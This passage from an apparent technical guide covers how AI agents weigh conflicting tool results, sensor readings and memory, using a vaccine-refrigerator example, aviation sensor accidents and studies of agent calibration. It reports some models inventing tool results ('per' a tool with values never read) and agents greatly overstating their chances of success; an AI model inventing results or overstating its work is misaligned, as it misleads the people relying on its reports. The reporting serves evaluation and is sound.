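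Kraishan tested an instruction to check every result and found no measurable effect. The instruction did not tell agents to make another query, and his 24 tasks may also have been too few to reveal an effect of a few percentage points.

Varlamov and colleagues found that prompts could do much more harm. A warning that the tool might be unreliable made Llama-3.1-8B keep its correct answer 13 percentage points more often, but follow a correct tool 7 points less often. After an error message, the warned model also declined to answer 61 points less often, so it gave more answers without a tool result to support them. An instruction to abstain and report disagreement with the tool was even worse, reducing how often the model followed a correct tool from 88% to 24%.

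### Labels, recency and forecasts

Tool providers could also attach information about reliability to their results. Yang and colleagues added labels to the corrupted search results and told the agents to consider them. A "low" reliability label reduced the share of wrong answers the agents adopted from 75.4% to 70.3%, while a "high" label barely changed it (74.9%). Even when the label gave a reliability of 0.10, the agents adopted 71.5% of the wrong answers. Source names also made little difference. The agents adopted 72.4% of the wrong answers when the label named Wikipedia and 71.1% when it named X. None of the labels had a clear effect when the agents weren't told to consider them.

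The researchers labelled only wrong results, so the study doesn't show what harm a "low" label would do when the result is right. All the results in a search also carried the same label, so agents could not use the labels to choose between them.

Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, found that models followed the more recent evidence more consistently than they followed the evidence described as more reliable. They gave seven open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, invented risk readings at one-minute intervals and asked them to predict whether a later value would be above or below 0.5. Each case included two conflicting pieces of evidence, such as a series of numbers and a written summary, and only one pointed to the right answer.

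When one source covered a more recent period, that source was always right, and the models mostly followed it. They made more mistakes when the researchers marked one source as unreliable. This comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers made a series of numbers unreliable by deleting half of its values. The remaining values could still show a trend, so a model might reasonably give them some weight.

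The largest drop in accuracy came when a forecasting tool contradicted the observations. The prompt said the tool had analysed the same observations the model could see, so the forecast added no independent evidence. Qwen3 and Gemma models still followed it, often so consistently that their accuracy was close to zero when the observations came before the forecast. They did much better when the observations came after it. Llama and Mistral models were less affected.

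These small models were tested on artificial data and chose A or B without writing out any reasoning, but builders should still check their agents for the same habits. For example, an agent monitoring vaccine storage that always uses the newest value would choose a 03:10 reading from a drifting probe over a 03:00 reading from a certified thermometer.

### Further training and steering

Yang and colleagues also further trained three open models using small sets of examples. After training on successful runs with correct search results, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy with correct results fell by 11 percentage points and its adoption of wrong results rose by 12. Training on pairs of better and worse responses reduced adoption in all three models, but only by 1.1 to 4.8 points, and it lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Only the 4.8-point reduction was clearly larger than expected by chance. Rewarding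 the models for correct answers left their accuracy almost unchanged and had no consistent effect on adoption.

Varlamov and colleagues trained four models on examples with both correct and incorrect tool results, and had better results with two of them. Gemma-2-9B kept its correct answers 17 points more often and also followed correct tool results 5.6 points more often. Llama-3.1-8B kept its correct answers 14 points more often with no clear loss. Mistral-7B kept its correct answers 42 points more often, but it did so by rejecting tool results in general, and it followed correct ones 28 points less often. Qwen2.5-7B did not improve.

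Varlamov and colleagues may have gotten better results partly because they trained and tested on the same kind of question, with the tool call already chosen, while Yang and colleagues tested agents that wrote their own search queries. Varlamov and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model and method, with prompts among the methods. Even in their easier setting, the method made the model less willing to decline to answer in 19 of the 20 combinations, either after a tool error or when a question had no answer.

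A model's internal activations are the numbers it computes while producing text. Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use these activations to distinguish correct from corrupted code results almost perfectly, even when the model had accepted both. The classifier may have detected a side effect of the corruption, such as extra digits, so the finding does not show that the activations represented whether a result was correct.

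The researchers then calculated the average difference between each model's activations after corrupted results and after correct ones, and added it in varying doses while the model worked on 100 new problems. A mild dose reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy with them from 23% to 29%, while its accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. The same relative dose reduced Gemma-4-31B's adoption only from 28% to 25%, and its accuracy with corrupted results fell from 17% to 7%. At the strongest dose, Qwen3-30B answered only 10% of the problems correctly even when the code executor returned the correct result.

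### Skipping, ignoring or inventing a result

An agent can also rely too little on its tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks that required a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. In these tasks, the tool returned a value that contradicted what the model had probably learned, and the model was supposed to use the tool's value. Another 250 tasks required no tool.

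The best model, Grok-4.3, used the tool correctly in 86.3% of the tasks that required one. For nearly every model, the most common failure was not calling the tool, which happened in 12 to 29% of tasks. Excluding two Llama-3.1 models, the models called the tool and then ignored its result in only 0.7 to 5.5% of tasks. Llama-3.1-8B ignored the result in 30% of tasks, and it also called a tool in 98% of the tasks that didn't require one.

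Ignored results were most common in finance. By a stricter count, which required the tool's value to appear in the answer, the median rate was 12.2% in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that models may rely on remembered share prices and similar figures instead of the returned ones.

Models that called the tool added invented details in at most 2.4% of tasks. Soni left two other models out of the ranking because they had made no valid tool calls. Their inventions were more serious, because some of their answers still began with "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by plausible values. The test software may have failed to recognise one model's calls. In the pharmacy, this would be like a log entry that reads "per probe A, 5.1 °C" when the agent had never read the probe.

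An agent that always called its tools and believed them would do perfectly on Soni's 750 tasks but have an override rate of 100% in the study by Yang and colleagues. An agent that rejected a strange share price would fail Soni's test, although the same caution would help it in Yang and colleagues' study. Builders therefore need to test the same agent both when the tool is right and when it is wrong.

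### When to follow the tool

Despite high override rates, an agent can be more accurate when it trusts its tools than when it relies on memory. The six models in the prompt tests answered about 53% of the search questions correctly without a tool and 94% with correct search results. Even if a wrong search result always leads to a wrong answer, an agent that believes every result is more accurate than one that never searches, unless more than 44% of the results are wrong (1 − 0.53/0.94). For arithmetic, where the models answered 86% of the problems correctly on their own, the limit is about 14%.

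When the tool and the model disagree, a builder can compare their error rates on that kind of question. Let q be the tool's error rate, estimated from a random sample of checked answers, and m the model's error rate without the tool. If their errors are independent, the chance that only the tool is right is (1 − q)m, and the chance that only the model is right is q(1 − m). The tool is more likely to be right when m is greater than q, so the agent should follow whichever source has the lower error rate.

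For facts that change, m rises after the model's training ends. Suppose a fact changes at random, r times a year on average. The chance that it has not changed after t years is e^(−rt). If the model was wrong about a share m₀ of such facts when its training ended, its error rate is now

m = 1 − (1 − m₀)e^(−rt).

The table assumes a tool that is wrong 4% of the time and a model that was wrong about 2% of facts when its training ended a year ago. In the remaining cases, neither is right.

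| Question | How often the answer changes | Model's error rate now | If they disagree, tool is right | If they disagree, model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does freezing spoil this vaccine? | Never | 2% | 32% | 66% |
| What is its recommended storage range? | Once in 10 years | 11% | 73% | 24% |
| Which lots has the manufacturer recalled? | Once a month | Nearly 100% | 96% | Almost never |

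With these error rates, the agent should prefer the model's memory only for facts that change less than about once in 50 years. If the tool were wrong 20% of the time, the agent should prefer the model's memory of the storage range too. But the model has no knowledge of the refrigerator's current temperature. It can recognise that 500 °C is impossible, but its expectation of 5 °C is no reason to reject a reading of 8.6 °C.

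The preferred source can still be wrong too often to act on. In the first row of the table, the model is wrong in about a third of the disagreements, so the agent should consult the manufacturer's leaflet before it discards a frozen delivery. The rule also doesn't catch errors that the tool and the model share, because the agent sees no conflict. For example, both may have taken a wrong storage range from the same web page.

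## Combining several sources that disagree

The refrigerator's three probes almost never show exactly the same temperature. Small differences are probably noise, so the agent can average them out. But if one probe shows 5 °C and another 15 °C, the average of 10 °C is probably wrong whichever probe is right. Every method of combining readings relies on assumptions about how the sources fail, and it can give a precise but wrong answer if they fail differently.

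### Weighted averages

Suppose probe A shows 5.0 °C and probe B shows 6.0 °C, and B's readings scatter twice as widely around the true temperature. Statisticians measure scatter by the standard deviation, here 0.5 °C for A and 1.0 °C for B, and call its square the variance. Inverse-variance weighting gives each reading a weight of one divided by its variance, which is 4 for A and 1 for B. The combined estimate is

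(4 × 5.0 + 1 × 6.0) / (4 + 1) = 5.2 °C,

and its standard deviation is 1/√(4 + 1), or about 0.45 °C. No other weighted average is more precise, provided that the probes have no bias, their errors are independent and the standard deviations are correct.

This method can fail completely if a probe jams. If the agent estimates each probe's standard deviation from the scatter of its recent readings, a probe stuck at 5.0 °C will seem perfectly precise and get almost all the weight. The standard deviations should therefore come from comparisons with a reference thermometer.

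The combined standard deviation also does not depend on how far apart the readings are. If B showed 15.0 °C instead of 6.0 °C, the estimate would be 7.0 °C, still with a standard deviation of 0.45 °C, although neither reading is consistent with 7.0 °C. The agent should therefore check that the readings are compatible before averaging them. It can square the gap between them and divide by the sum of their variances, here 1.25. If both probes work as assumed and their errors follow a bell curve, the result exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time. A gap of 1 °C gives 0.8, well below that threshold, and a gap of 10 °C gives 80, far above it.

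### The Kalman filter and surprising readings

An agent that reads a probe every ten minutes can also use its earlier estimates. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, predicts the current temperature from the previous estimate and then combines the prediction with the new reading. If the prediction has variance P and the reading has variance R, the update is

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction), where K = P / (P + R).

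Suppose the prediction is 5.0 °C, the reading is 5.4 °C, and both have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. Then K is 0.5 and the new estimate is 5.2 °C. Its variance is (1 − K)P, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.35 °C. This is inverse-variance weighting again, with the prediction as one of the sources. Before the next reading, the filter increases P to allow for real changes in the refrigerator over those ten minutes.

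The compatibility check works here too. If the next reading is 9.0 °C instead, the gap is 4.0 °C and the squared gap divided by P + R is 16 / 0.5 = 32, far above the limit of 6.63. A filter with this test rejects the reading and keeps its estimate at 5.0 °C, while a filter without it would move the estimate to 7.0 °C.

Rejecting the reading is right if an electrical disturbance caused it. But the test would also reject the reading if someone had left the door open and the refrigerator really were at 9.0 °C, because it measures how badly a reading fits the prediction, and a reading taken after a sudden real change also fits badly.

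The filter can keep rejecting correct readings for a long time. Suppose the refrigerator stays at 9.0 °C and the filter adds 0.04 to P for every ten minutes without an accepted reading, which corresponds to a typical temperature change of 0.2 °C. A reading of 9.0 °C passes the test only once P + R reaches 16 / 6.63, or about 2.41. That takes 48 readings, or eight hours, and the vaccine in the earlier example could tolerate only four hours above 8 °C.

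A surprising reading is therefore a reason to read the probe again and compare it with the others. A builder can also make the filter restart after, say, three surprising readings in a row that agree with one another. The filter would then accept the readings caused by the open door, but it would also accept those from a probe stuck at 9.0 °C.

Even when nothing is wrong, the test rejects 1% of readings, or about four of the 432 that the agent collects each day. It also misses slow drift when the prediction comes from the same probe as the reading, because the two drift together and no gap appears.

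### Votes, medians and intervals

With three or more sources, an agent can limit the influence of any one of them by using the median, or middle value, instead of the average. If the probes show 5.1, 5.3 and 15.0 °C, the average is 8.5 °C, which would wrongly suggest that the vaccine is too warm, while the median is 5.3 °C. One faulty probe out of three cannot move the median outside the range of the other two.

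For yes-or-no readings, the equivalent is a majority vote. *Time/Computationally Optimal Network Architecture* (GayathriDevi, Deepika and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a system that concludes there is a fire because three of its five detectors report one. The paper also mentions that fire detection can use the highest reading instead of a typical one, which makes sense when a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm.

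The vaccine agent faces the same choice. Suppose each of the three probes sounds an alarm 95% of the time when the refrigerator is too warm and 2% of the time when it is fine, and that the probes err independently. The last column assumes that the refrigerator is too warm at 1% of readings, as in the earlier calculation for a single alarm.

| Rule for raising the alarm | Overheating detected | False alarms when the refrigerator is fine | Chance that an alarm is real |
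|---|---|---|---|
| Any probe alarms | 99.99% | 5.9% | 15% |
| At least two alarm | 99.3% | 0.12% | 89% |
| All three alarm | 85.7% | 0.0008% | 99.9% |

The agent can use a different rule for each action. One alarm could be enough for the agent to message the pharmacist, while an order to destroy the stock could require all three.

Some sensors report a range instead of a single value. Keith Marzullo's method combines these ranges, assuming that at most f of n sensors are faulty and that a working sensor's range always contains the true value. At least n − f ranges must then contain the true value, so the method returns the smallest interval that includes every point lying in at least n − f ranges.

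If the probes report [4, 6], [5, 7] and [10, 12] °C and at most one is faulty, the true temperature must lie in at least two of the ranges, so the result is [5, 6]. If two probes could be faulty, one range would be enough, and the result would be [4, 12], which is too wide to be useful. The result therefore depends heavily on f, the assumed maximum number of faulty probes, and the readings alone may not show that f was wrong. For example, if two probes jam at [4, 6] while the third correctly reports [8, 10], the method with f = 1 returns the wrong range, [4, 6].

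The result of Marzullo's method can also jump when a reading barely changes. If the third range were [7, 9], it would touch [5, 7] at 7 °C and the method would return [5, 7]. With [7.01, 9], it would return [5, 6]. GayathriDevi and colleagues describe an alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier that avoids such jumps. With f = 1, it takes the second-highest lower limit and the second-lowest upper limit. This gives [5, 7] in both cases, which is wider than Marzullo's interval in the second case.

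Richard Brooks and Sitharama Iyengar's method addresses cases where several agents use the same sensors and a faulty sensor sends them different values. It starts from the same regions as Marzullo's method but returns a single estimate as well as an interval. The estimate is the average of the regions' midpoints, with each midpoint weighted by the number of ranges that cover its region.

Suppose two agents both receive [4, 6] from A and [5, 7] from B, while the faulty probe C sends [5.5, 8] to the first agent and [10, 12] to the second. For the first agent, two ranges cover 5 to 5.5 °C, all three cover 5.5 to 6 °C, and two cover 6 to 7 °C. Its estimate is

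(2 × 5.25 + 3 × 5.75 + 2 × 6.5) / 7 ≈ 5.8 °C.

The second agent has only the region from 5 to 6 °C, so its estimate is 5.5 °C. The two agents' estimates differ by 0.3 °C. The midpoints of Marzullo's intervals would have been 6.0 and 5.5 °C, a difference of 0.5 °C.

Temprana Alonso, Shirani and Iyengar (2022), in *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks*, report that the improvement over Marzullo's method is in the worst-case agreement between agents. They also prove that agreement and accuracy can conflict. In the extreme case, agents that always answer 5 °C agree perfectly but learn nothing from the probes. A single agent with a single refrigerator has no other agents to agree with, so the median or Marzullo's method will usually be enough.

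### When there are only two sources

If probe A shows 8.6 °C and probe B shows 5.2 °C, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the gap is far too large to be noise. But a fault in either probe would explain it equally well, and the vaccine agent, unlike the revised 737 MAX software, has no safe default when its sensors disagree.

Past error rates help a little. If probe A is wrong 5% of the time and probe B 1% of the time, with independent errors, then by the same calculation as for a tool and a model's memory, A is the wrong one in about 84% of cases where exactly one probe is wrong. B is wrong in the other 16%, which is still too high a risk for the pharmacist to go on using the vaccine.

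The agent can often learn more from a small experiment. If it lowers the thermostat by one degree, a working probe should show a lower temperature within an hour or so, and a jammed probe will not. The change is safe whichever probe is right, because even if the refrigerator is at 5.2 °C, it would stay well above 2 °C. This experiment would not reveal a constant bias, because a probe that always reads 3 °C too high would still show the drop. To check for that, the pharmacist could put both probes in an ice bath.

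She could also put the probes side by side. If they then agree, both earlier readings were probably right and one part of the refrigerator is warmer than the other. Discarding either reading would then have been a mistake.

### Shared errors

A second alarm can be very strong evidence or no evidence at all. With the same assumptions as before, one alarm from probe A raises the probability that the refrigerator is too warm from 1% to 32%. The second step is easiest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. An alarm is 0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely when the refrigerator is too warm as when it is fine, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 47.5:

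| Evidence | Odds that the refrigerator is too warm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence yet | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Probe A alarms | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |
| Probe B also alarms, independently | 22.8 to 1 | 96% |
| Probe B only repeats A's signal | 0.48 to 1 | 32% |

Real probes probably fall between the last two rows. Suppose A and B both sit near the door, and warm air from outside that causes a false alarm in A also causes one in B half the time. If the refrigerator is too warm, B still gives an alarm 95% of the time. B's alarm then multiplies the odds by only 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the probability that the refrigerator is too warm is 48% instead of 96%.

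When a working probe does not alarm, that is also evidence. If A and B alarm independently, the probability is 96%, but it falls to 54% if C does not alarm. An agent that stops reading probes after two alarms would miss this evidence.

For averages, there is a simple way to express how much shared errors cost. Suppose n sources are equally precise and the errors of any two have the same correlation r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If each source has variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n. That is the same variance as the average of

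n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent sources, which is called the effective number of sources. Five probes with a correlation of 0.6 count as 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more probes hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Five probes with a correlation of 0.1 count as about 3.6.

Correlation also changes the best weights. In the earlier example, A had a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and B had 1.0 °C. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight for B would be zero, so the combined standard deviation would be the same as A's. At a higher correlation, the best weight for B would be negative.

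Estimating r requires comparing the sources' errors rather than their readings, because the readings of even two perfect probes rise and fall together with the refrigerator's temperature. The pharmacist needs a reference thermometer to see whether A and B tend to be wrong at the same times. Even then, the estimate can miss a rare shared fault, since two probes may have unrelated errors for years and then fail together when someone spills water on both.

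### Two frozen sensors on flight 888T

On 27 November 2008, XL Airways Germany flight 888T, an Airbus A320, crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. It was a check flight before the airline returned the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand. The official French account is BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage (66)* (2010).

The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors. *Hands across the sea* (David and Sartorius, 2011), by two BEA investigators, explains that workers had rinsed the fuselage three days earlier without protecting the sensors. Water got into two of them and froze during cruise. According to extracts from the official report that James Albright published with his own comments, the two sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, both normal for cruise. They stuck at almost the same time, and the monitoring system did not warn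 the crew.

Near the end of the flight, the crew decided to demonstrate the automatic protections that keep an A320 from reaching too high an angle of attack. They slowed the aircraft and waited for the protections to activate. But two sensors were frozen at a cruise angle, so the protections could not work, and the displays showed limit speeds that were too low.

The third sensor was working, and it set off the stall warning at 99 knots. The captain increased thrust and pushed the nose down. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer fully nose-up, and it soon became unavailable. The captain did not use the manual trim wheel, and he lost control. The recording ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

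The frozen sensors were only part of the cause. The crew had improvised the check at about 4,000 feet, far below the altitude in Airbus's manual. The Flight Safety Foundation also reports that the pilots lacked training and experience in such flights and that poor coordination among the three pilots in the cockpit contributed.

The aircraft also had independent evidence against the two frozen sensors. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack. Another calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used, so the ice could not affect its result. The two results differed enough to produce a message asking the crew to check the weight, but according to the official findings in Albright's extracts, the crew did not notice the message.

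The clearest case of a computer rejecting the correct sensor comes from an Airbus A321 climbing over Spain on 5 November 2014, when two of its angle-of-attack sensors froze. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, they showed about 4.5° when the limit at that speed was 4.2°, so the protection pushed the nose down. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that a flight computer then rejected the data from the third air data unit, whose sensor had not frozen, because its angle of attack differed from the other two. The earlier case of flight 888T is less clear, though the findings establish that two frozen sensors disabled the protections and that the third worked.

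The crew could fly level only by holding the control stick well back. They eventually disabled the protection by switching off one of the two air data units with frozen sensors. The computer had already rejected the third unit, so this left it with too few valid sources. The aircraft went on to Munich.

The same kind of sensor failure kept the protection from acting when flight 888T needed it and made it act when the A321 didn't. Similarly, an agent that accepts the majority reading may overlook spoiled vaccine if two probes jam at 5 °C, or destroy good vaccine if they jam at 9 °C.

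### Gazpromavia flight 9608

Maintenance work can also make several sensors wrong in the same direction. On 12 July 2024, Gazpromavia flight 9608, a Sukhoi Superjet returning from a maintenance check, crashed near Kolomna, south-east of Moscow, killing all three crew members. The Interstate Aviation Committee's *RRJ-95LR-100 RA-89049 12.07.2024* (2024) describes how the aircraft went into a descent that the crew could not stop, even with the control stick fully back. At the end of the recording, it was descending at 17,000 feet per minute.

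The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Crash of a Sukhoi Superjet 100-95LR near Apraksino* attributes the crash to someone mixing up the covers of the left and right angle-of-attack sensors during maintenance. This made the sensors of both primary air data systems read too high. The combined value reached the threshold for the angle-of-attack protection, which activated. FlightGlobal's *Crashed Superjet’s erroneous angle-of-attack readings traced to swapped overlay plates* also attributes the crash to this mix-up. Comparing the two primary systems would have been a poor test because both were wrong in the same direction.

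Other data on the aircraft conflicted with the readings. Just before the first descent, the aircraft was in nearly level flight with its nose 5 to 6° above the horizon, but the recorded angle of attack was 10 to 11°. In steady, level flight these two angles should be about equal, so the recorded angle was probably about 5° too high. Engineers have studied ways to automate this kind of check by estimating the angle of attack from accelerometers, gyroscopes and pressure measurements, then comparing the estimate with the sensor's reading. A large difference suggests a fault, even if all the angle-of-attack sensors agree.

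A fourth refrigerator probe of the same model would add less protection than a different kind of evidence. If all three probes show a steady 5 °C but the compressor has run continuously for six hours, something is probably wrong. The builder can look for common causes by listing what the probes share, such as power supply, software, location, manufacturer and last calibration. Having different people service the probes on different days would also help, because on flights 888T and 9608 a single piece of ground work affected two sensors. These measures are not enough if someone falsifies several sources together, which a later section covers.

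### Language models as witnesses

An agent can put the same question to several language models and compare their answers, much as a court compares witnesses. The value of this depends heavily on how often the models make the same mistakes. If three models are about equally accurate and their errors have the correlation of 0.77 that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found, their average forecast is worth

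3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

independent forecasts. At that correlation, even a hundred models would be worth no more than 1.3. Three human forecasters, with the typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5. The figure of 0.77 comes from one set of forecasting questions and may be lower for other kinds of work, such as arithmetic.

The formula applies to numerical estimates, so answers chosen from a list need a different calculation. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and each picks at random among the three wrong options when it errs, both are right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 1.3%. When they agree, they are therefore right 98% of the time.

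Now suppose both models are wrong on 12% of questions and, as in the study of Colombian law, pick the same wrong option in 87% of those cases. They are both right on 72% of questions and give the same wrong answer on about 10.4%. An answer they agree on is then right 87% of the time, not much better than the 80% for one model alone.

Giving the models different evidence may help more than choosing models from different companies. If the agent needs a vaccine's storage temperature range, one model could read the manufacturer's leaflet and another the public health guidance. Each should answer before seeing the other's reply, or the second may repeat the first. The agent should also ask where each answer came from, in case several models used the same web page.

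Consulting more models about the current temperature adds no new measurement, though they might help interpret an existing one, for example by detecting that a logged reading is in the wrong unit.

### Reporting a conflict instead of choosing

Some conflicts remain after the agent has checked every source it can reach. Whether it should then choose which source to believe or report the conflict depends on the cost of waiting. Suppose for simplicity that the vaccine stock is spoiled if the refrigerator was too warm, and let p be the probability that it was. Destroying the stock has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $20,000. If giving patients spoiled vaccine costs $100,000, continuing to use the stock has an expected loss of p × $100,000. It costs $400 to lock the stock away until the pharmacist has checked.

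Destroying the stock at once is better than locking it away only if (1 − p) × $20,000 is less than $400, so p must be above 98%. Continuing to use it is better only if p is below 0.4%. Between these limits, the agent should lock the stock away and report the conflict. One alarm (32%) and even two independent alarms (96%) are within this range. Three alarms would justify destroying the stock, but only if the builder has good evidence that the probes are independent. If nobody could check the stock for several days, waiting would cost more and the range would be narrower.

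More evidence about reliability does not settle every conflict, because sometimes none of the sources is wrong. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents TANGLE, a benchmark of 541 requests to a personal assistant whose stored records conflict and, by design, do not determine a single answer. In 193 cases, a preference depends on a circumstance that the request doesn't mention. In 121, the person keeps switching between habits. In the other 227, sources disagree and it is unclear which has authority.

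Sources about a single vaccine refrigerator can disagree for several reasons. Two probes may show 4 °C and 7 °C because they are on different shelves. One probe may show 4 °C and later 7 °C because the compressor switches on and off. The manufacturer's leaflet and the pharmacy's policy may set different limits on how long vaccine can stay warm. Averaging the two limits would match neither document, and always following the newer one could also be wrong.

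In one of the benchmark's cases, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim. The written policy requires a separate claim, but someone has verbally granted an exception, and the records don't show whether that person had the authority. A good answer would be to keep all the evidence and get the exception confirmed in writing. The researchers list other reasonable responses to a conflict, such as giving a conditional answer, asking a question, delaying the decision or trying something reversible. Because several responses can be acceptable, they score how the assistant handles the conflict rather than whether it picks a particular answer.

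The researchers tested five models in two ways. When the models received all the relevant records directly, they recognised conflicts more reliably than they adjusted their recommendations or asked for the missing information. When a separate memory system first had to extract the records from months of conversation, it often kept the topic but lost the circumstances, the time or the source, so the models were less likely to recognise the conflict. In the pharmacy, a memory system would cause the same problem if it reduced "7 °C, top shelf, door open" and "4 °C, bottom shelf, door closed" to "about 5 °C".

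Yang, Xu and colleagues also found that fixed rules were not enough, whether they always selected one record or always gave a cautious reply. They propose that an agent first identify what is unresolved and then choose a response that fits. The benchmark's personas and conversations are synthetic, and real users may supply the missing detail without being asked. But the approach suits the refrigerator case, where telling the pharmacist only that the readings conflict would give them little to work with.

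A more useful message would be: "Since 03:00, probe A on the top shelf has shown 8.6 °C and probe B on the bottom shelf 5.2 °C. Both were last calibrated in January. The stock is locked away. Please measure the top shelf with the spare thermometer before 07:00." The deadline is 07:00 because the stock would reach its four-hour limit then if probe A is right. If the agent reported only the weighted average, the pharmacist would have no reason to get up and take that measurement.

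## Using an agent's stated confidence in its own work

Most decisions about how far to let an agent work alone require a probability, as the rule for locking the stock away did. The easiest way to get one is to ask the agent how likely its work is to be right. Language models readily give a number, but someone has to compare these numbers with the outcomes before anyone relies on them.

### Calibration and discrimination

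When a calibrated agent gives jobs a 70% chance of success, about 70% of them succeed. Discrimination is how well an agent's confidence scores rank successes above failures. An agent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

Suppose the vaccine agent enters ten deliveries in the stock database and states its confidence in each entry. The pharmacist then counts the vials. The agent stated 90% confidence in six entries, and four of those are right. It stated 60% confidence in the other four, and one is right.

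The expected calibration error, or ECE, groups jobs with similar stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and success rate, weighting each gap by the size of the group:

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.25| = 0.28.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect forecaster scores 0. Here the score is

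(4 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 1 × 0.4² + 3 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.29.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The five successes and five failures form 25 pairs. The success has the higher score in 12 pairs and the same score in 11, so AUROC is (12 + 5.5) / 25 = 0.70.

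The pharmacist could now correct the scores by treating the agent's "90%" as 67% and its "60%" as 25%. She could also ignore the scores and assume 50% for every delivery, since half of the entries were right.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own numbers | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| Corrected numbers | 0 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The correction fixes the calibration completely but leaves the ranking as it was. Assuming 50% every time is also perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't tell the pharmacist which deliveries to check. (Ten deliveries are far too few for a real correction, and scoring it on the same ten makes it look better than it is.)

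For the same reason, the Brier score can improve a lot without any improvement in ranking. An agent that always reports 77% confidence and succeeds 22% of the time has a Brier score of 0.22 × 0.23² + 0.78 × 0.77², or 0.474. If it always reported 22%, the score would be 0.172. The AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, because a constant confidence doesn't separate successful runs from failed ones.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey with its own experiments, that ECE also depends on how researchers group the scores and tends to come out too high in small samples.

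### Estimates before, during and after coding work

The figures of 77% and 22% are real averages for one model. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. The average task involves changing 107 lines across about four files, and a solution counts as working if it passes automated tests.

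A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. Before the first agent started, the second could read the task and the code but could not run anything. During the work, it saw the record of the run up to the one-quarter, halfway and three-quarter points. Afterwards, it saw the finished change, which it reviewed in one version without special instructions and in another with instructions to find bugs before giving an estimate. An agent judging its own run might give somewhat different estimates from those of a second copy.

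| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate before | Average estimate after | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every average estimate is too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini's estimates after the work had a Brier score of 0.65, worse than the 0.474 of an agent that always says 77%, because many of them were close to 100% whether or not it had solved the task.

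The models were also poor at ranking their runs by likelihood of success. Before the work, AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.64 for Claude and 0.53 for Gemini. Afterwards, although the reviewing agent had more information, it fell to 0.58, 0.55 and 0.51. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking change distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the first estimate of success was 45%, because the agent couldn't look up the exact name of a browser setting. The finished code failed, but it looked tidy, and the reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance of success after seeing it.

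That explanation may be right, but the study is too small to show that early estimates rank better. The 95% range for GPT's AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 afterwards. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 afterwards. Early estimates scored higher for all three models, but by chance alone all three would differ in the same direction one time in four. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger, since the estimates exceeded the success rates by 34 to 77 percentage points.

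The agents' estimates fell as they worked. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which was below its real success rate, and GPT's dropped from 67% to 47%. The drop made GPT's average more accurate. But falling confidence gave almost no indication of which runs would fail, because it fell about as much in runs that succeeded. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in its successful runs, so a supplier who stopped Claude whenever its confidence dropped would lose successful runs as well as failing ones. Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run, but with only 22 solved tasks this could easily be chance.

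### Looking for bugs and recalibrating

Instructing the models to look for bugs improved calibration in all three. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

In one task, the agent had to make a library catalogue return a missing identifier. Its change, which failed, added one line to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer thought the addition was sensible and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, noticed that a later function would drop the field again, and gave the change a 25% chance.

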